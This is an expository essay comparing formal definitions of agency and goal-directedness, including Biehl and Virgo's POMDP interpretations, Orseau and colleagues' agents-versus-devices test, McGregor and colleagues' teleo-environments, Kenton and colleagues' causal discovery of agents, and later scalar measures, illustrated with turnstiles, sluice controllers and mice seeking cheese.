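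A coin unlocks a turnstile, and a push on the bar locks it again. In one reading, the unlocked turnstile is certain that the world is in an "unlocked" condition, considers a coin and a push equally likely, and wants its bar to be free. This reading gives every input a positive probability, so unlike the light switch's reading, it never relies on the exemption for subjectively impossible inputs. Banning models that rule out inputs would therefore not exclude it.

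Requiring the hidden states to be something real outside the machine doesn't help much either, because the observer can redescribe them as facts about what has happened to the turnstile. "Unlocked" then means that the last event was a coin, and the reading begins to sound sensible. On this reading, the turnstile knows whether somebody has paid and wants to let paying customers through. But if the manufacturer had wired it backwards, so that a coin locks it and a push unlocks it, the same construction would interpret it as wanting to keep paying customers out, and it would still be acting optimally. For anything a finite deterministic machine does, there is some reading under which it isn't a mistake.

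Each of these machines always solves some POMDP. This doesn't contradict the proposal, since Biehl and Virgo never say that the existence of such a POMDP makes a machine interesting. Anything informative must come from which POMDPs a machine solves. The turnstile's POMDP is a copy of its own transition table with its output table as the goal, so an observer has to describe the whole mechanism before attributing anything to it. The sluice controller's POMDP can be specified with a few numbers about rivers, gauges and costs, however large the controller's memory is.

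### Noisy machines almost never qualify

A small amount of randomness reverses this conclusion. A discrete machine that can move from any state to any state under every input still has only trivial interpretations when the model includes its actions. The optimal policy gives one action per belief, so a POMDP can fit the machine only if its output never varies. The paper does not state this consequence either.

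So if the turnstile's lock has a one-in-a-trillion chance at each step of ending up in the wrong position, the turnstile can no longer be interpreted as an agent. A turnstile that has rusted shut still can, whatever random changes go on inside it, because one belief and one action are enough to interpret it. It is hard to think of a notion of agency that should count the rusted turnstile as an agent but not the working one.

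A machine with less pervasive noise can sometimes still be read as pursuing a goal. If the machine might move to either of two states on the same input, those states must share a belief, and so an output, unless the machine's attributed belief beforehand ruled that input out. The spare bit in the sluice controller is allowed because its flips never affect the gate. Because ruled-out inputs are exempt, the machine needs only one input in each state to which it responds deterministically. The observer can attribute to it certainty that this input will come next, and it may then respond at random to all the others.

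The exclusion of noisy machines also depends on how the definition treats ties. In some POMDPs several actions are equally good for a given belief, and under the definition $\pi^*$ picks one of them. If the machine could instead choose among the tied actions according to its internal state, an observer could set the reward to the same constant everywhere and attribute a single unchanging belief to the machine. Every action would then be optimal, and every machine, however noisy, would count as an agent indifferent to what happens. Biehl and Virgo's wording avoids this result, but it seems odd for the distinction between agents and non-agents to depend on a convention about ties.

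Real hardware is noisy, but an observer can count the noise as an input instead of idealising the machine. Any finite random machine is equivalent to a deterministic one with an extra input that supplies the randomness. If the observer counts thermal jolts to the lock among the turnstile's inputs, the turnstile is deterministic again and the copying construction applies. Whether the same physical object qualifies therefore depends on what the observer counts as an input, and Biehl and Virgo assume somebody has already made that choice.

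### Optimal behaviour without exact beliefs

Even without noise, the requirement of exact updating can rule out every digital computer, as it does in Biehl and Virgo's own example. If Sondik's machine starts at 0.5 and keeps receiving input 1, its state goes to 0.648, then 0.661, then 0.663, and so on towards a limit that it never reaches. These beliefs are all different, so the machine needs infinitely many states. A digital computer has finitely many, so it must eventually round one belief to another. However many decimal places it keeps, it cannot be consistently interpreted as a solver of Sondik's POMDP that starts from even odds.

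Rounding need not reduce the manufacturer's earnings. Hansen's algorithm for computing policies solves the marketing problem with a controller that has only three memory states. If it starts in the right state, the controller earns as much on average as any policy can, without tracking a probability. Each memory state serves for a range of beliefs, which keeps the controller small but also makes it fail the condition on beliefs.

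So the definition does not allow this controller to be interpreted as solving the marketing problem, even though that is its purpose and it solves the problem optimally. But because the controller is finite and deterministic, it does qualify as an agent whose goal is to give whatever outputs it gives. A test based only on outputs would allow the marketing interpretation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later paper in the same research programme, interprets a system using only its externally observable behaviour, not its internal states.

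## How does this differ from behavioural and causal definitions?

Biehl and Virgo's definition is about a machine's internal states. A behavioural definition uses only inputs and outputs, so an observer can apply it without examining the system's internals. A causal definition depends on how a system's behaviour would change if its actions had different effects.

### Weighing agents against devices

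*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the choice between Dennett's stances into a statistical comparison. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and tries to predict the outputs in two ways. A *device* description is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from what has happened so far. An *agent* description specifies an environment and a utility function. It predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for that utility, but allows some rate of error, so a system can make mistakes and still count as an agent.

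The observer gives every description a prior weight. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the weighted mixture of devices gives to the observed outputs, and $M_g$ the probability that the weighted mixture of agents gives to them. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("heat when it is too cold") and its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple to describe. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead is more clearly an agent, because its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal of winning at Go takes one line to state.

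Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid maze with four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions were rules for choosing the next move from the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. There are about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules of this kind, and the mixture also included noisy ones. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

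| Path | Devices | Agents | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

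The agent mixture made the direct path to the magenta balloon about 940 times as probable as the device mixture did. The method still classified the slow path to the blue balloon as an agent's, because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever reach that balloon. For the path that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can switch goals. With fixed goals, the agent mixture scored 92.14, and the method would have classified the path as a device's. The method classified the random path as a device's with probability 0.92, although both mixtures predicted that path worse than pure guessing, which would score 138.6. The method has no third option for behaviour that neither description explains.

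These results depend heavily on the four goals, which Orseau and colleagues picked by hand. If we add a fifth goal, with the same weight as the others, that rewards only the move that continues the circle, their formula lowers the agents' figure for the circling path from 37.48 to less than 4.9. The triangle is then classified as an agent, at odds of about half a million to one. Their general framework allows such goals, because utility can depend on the whole history. They noticed a version of this problem themselves, which is that everything may look like an agent if every device can also be described as one. Their suggestion to penalise complicated goals more heavily seems sensible, but the size of the penalty is another choice, and they didn't test the penalty in the maze.

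### Any deterministic behaviour can be the only right one

McGregor and colleagues showed in January 2025 how general this problem is. Like Orseau and colleagues, they ignored internal states, but they assumed that the observer knows the system's complete behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after every possible history.

Biehl and Virgo attribute to the system a *teleo-environment*, which is an imagined environment that signals success. At each step, it receives the system's action and produces an input for the system and a signal of "success" or "no success", which the system doesn't receive. The system's attributed goal is for success to happen at least once, and its behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour makes that more probable. A teleo-environment therefore covers both the beliefs and the goal attributed to the system.

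Every behaviour is optimal in an environment where success never occurs, so optimality alone doesn't rule out any behaviour. McGregor and colleagues therefore asked when a behaviour is *uniquely* optimal, so that the attributed goal determines exactly what the system will do. They proved that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* constructs an environment that sends random inputs and gives success with probability 3/4 at each step, as long as the system has so far done exactly what the chosen behaviour prescribes. After the first deviation, the environment never gives success again. A system that never deviates is certain to succeed eventually. Any other behaviour has some chance of deviating after some history. Because the inputs are random, there is a positive probability that this history occurs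 and that the system has not yet succeeded by then. The other behaviour therefore has a positive probability of never succeeding, which makes it strictly worse. For the turnstile, the environment would send coins and pushes at random and stop giving success the first time the bar was in the wrong position.

The converse holds because a behaviour that randomises is a mixture of other behaviours. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better. The randomising behaviour therefore can't be the only best choice.

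The copying construction for finite deterministic machines gave a similar result, but it used their internal states. The theorem about teleo-environments covers any deterministic behaviour, including behaviour that no finite machine could produce. McGregor and colleagues call it "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The systems that are uniquely optimal for something have only determinism in common, so they share no more specific behaviour that an experimenter could look for. McGregor and colleagues cite *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome this challenge. Because a suitable goal is always available, the distinction between agents and devices has to come from the observer's weights. The theorem doesn't show that Orseau and colleagues' calculations are wrong.

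McGregor and colleagues have no such weights, and they admit that their framework cannot rank one permissible attribution as better or more natural than another. They doubt that explaining a real agent by the endless exam would ever be useful. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, where the system only has to do as well as its limits allow.

Such limits do change which behaviours a goal can single out as best. In Biehl and Virgo's version of a classic puzzle, a driver with no memory must turn off a motorway at the second of many identical exits. A driver who always turns will leave at the first exit, and one who never turns will drive on forever. If the driver turns with probability $p$ at each exit, the chance of success is $(1-p)p$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal behaviour for a memoryless driver, even though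 it is random. But an observer still can't determine from this which limits or goals to attribute to a real system.

### Would it adapt?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, so a test based only on what the rock does could mistake it for an agent with that goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this as one objection to *Agents and Devices*. They instead define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not be larger if the pipe were wider.

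Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the ground is icy, so it ends up in the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and in the opposite one otherwise. Its final position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise, and $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right.

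An ordinary causal graph of this setup has the arrows $D \to X \to U$. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each variable, which fixes how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism variable is the mouse's decision rule for $D$, the slip setting $p$ for $X$, and the cheese setting $q$ for $U$.

An experimenter then changes the mechanisms for long enough for the mouse to learn about the change. If $q$ falls to 0.1, the mouse learns to go left. If $p$ falls to 0.25, it also learns to go left, because it will then usually slip to the right when it tries to go left. Moving the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has settled on a rule would not show this, since the mouse would have no chance to adapt.

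The discovery algorithm does this systematically. For each pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair, and draws an arrow if the other one responds. Here it finds arrows from both $p$ and $q$ to the decision rule. Two further experiments separate what the mouse is after from what is only a means:

- The experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops responding to $p$, so its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Nothing in the graph depends on $U$, so there is no similar link to cut for $q$.
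- The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse now stops responding to $q$ as well, which shows that it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.

The arrow from $q$ passes both tests, so the algorithm labels $D$ a decision and $U$ a utility. A clockwork mouse that always went right would get the cheese just as often in the original setting, but its rule would never change, so the algorithm would find no agent.

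Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent in the system responds optimally to every change of mechanism, which is a demanding assumption for a real mouse. If the assumptions don't all hold, the algorithm may find decisions that aren't there.

The definition excludes many systems that seem to pursue goals. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so on its own it is not an agent. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more reward. The training process adapts to changes in the environment, but the finished policy usually doesn't.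 In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Biehl and Virgo say that one difference is that their definition, unlike this one, ignores the creation process. They leave a detailed comparison for later and only outline a discovery algorithm of their own, which would take a machine and try to find a POMDP that the machine can be interpreted as solving. For a finite deterministic machine, that search could stop immediately because the copying construction always gives an answer, so a useful algorithm would need some way to prefer other answers.

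### Two identical controllers

Suppose engineers train a sluice controller in a simulated river and then switch off its learning. Elsewhere, pieces of scrap fall together by chance and form a controller with the same internal states, transitions and outputs. Both controllers are finite and deterministic.

| Test | What the observer must know | Trained controller | Chance controller |
|---|---|---|---|
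| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and outputs, and prior weights for devices and goals | Some probability of being an agent | The same probability, given the same record and weights |
| McGregor and colleagues | The response to every possible history | Uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment | Uniquely optimal for the same one |
| Biehl and Virgo | Every internal transition and output | An agent, relative to each POMDP it solves | An agent, relative to the same POMDPs |
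| Kenton and colleagues | How the decision rule would change if closing the gate had different effects | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its training | Not an agent, with or without its origin |

Only the causal test separates the two controllers, and only if we count the training process as part of the system. If both controllers kept learning from the gauge and could adjust to a gate that worked in reverse, both would be agents under this test, even though one arose by accident. Orseau and colleagues' observer could also treat the two differently by starting with different prior odds, since their framework allows background knowledge.

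Biehl and Virgo's test parts from the behavioural ones over other cases, such as Hansen's three-state controller for the marketing problem.

Which test to prefer depends on what we want to find out. If the engineers plan to reverse the gate, they need to know whether anything will adapt, which the causal test is designed to determine. Past behaviour can't answer this, because the trained controller and the accident have behaved identically. But if we want to know what the controller believes the river is doing now, the controller's history seems irrelevant. Two physically identical objects will do the same thing next, and Biehl and Virgo's approach gives them the same beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. The behavioural approach has the great practical advantage that we can use it when we can neither open the system nor change its world. Orseau and colleagues' version also tolerates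 mistakes and stays closest to Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is justified only if it predicts well.

### Measuring goal-directedness

More recent work tries to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that one can draw the causal graph of a mouse looking for cheese with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when the graph includes them. (Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.) Their own measure, which doesn't need mechanism variables, depends on how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing.

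Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. For each level of success, the method takes the most random behaviour that reaches that level, and uses whichever of these behaviours best predicts the mouse. Here the best predictor is going towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability of its predictions is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident.

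This gives an observer a way to rank goals. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal behaviour in a small grid with a cliff. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 when one square counted as the goal to 18.9 when four did, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But the ranking depends on which variables the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as the turnstile could be interpreted as wanting to do whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over states of the world. The score also covers only the situations the system meets, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that Kenton-style interventions might help to find goals that still apply in other situations.

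A system may also fail at a goal because it lacks the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates lack of skill from lack of goal-directedness by comparing a system's performance with what it would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. In a task about building towers of blocks, a model that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but that alone doesn't lower its score. Biehl and Virgo's definition similarly allows for false beliefs, but not for clumsy reasoning.

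Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend the causal account to groups. One of their examples is a learning system with two parts: an "actor", which chooses actions that the "critic" scores highly, and the critic, whose objective is to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but a simpler causal model that treats them as one agent maximising reward can still be faithful to the detailed one. Under their definition, every variable is an agent if its utility is constant, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This condition excludes the rock but, as defined, still admits something that changes its behaviour for no reason, if its utility is constant.

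In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Lionel Levine (2026) treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done. Agency seems to increase from a thermostat to a chess engine to a human being, and Levine asks what is increasing. The survey sets out two candidate accounts. In one, an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, much as in a POMDP. In the other, which comes from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive, and the agent acts to bring those observations about.

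Levine also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that connects adaptation with belief. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and which one works depends on a hidden condition. An experimenter sets how likely the condition is, tells the agent, and watches for the point at which it switches treatments. The two must look equally good to the agent at that point, so if we know its utility, we can calculate how effective it takes each treatment to be. The theorem generalises this by showing that, under certain conditions, an agent that chooses well across enough such changes reveals a causal model of its environment. It doesn't show how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally, which is the question an interpretation map addresses. We also need to know the utility, because without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't reveal both the model and the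 goal. If a sluice controller closes its gate after a single "high" reading, we can interpret it as trusting the gauge or as being especially averse to floods.
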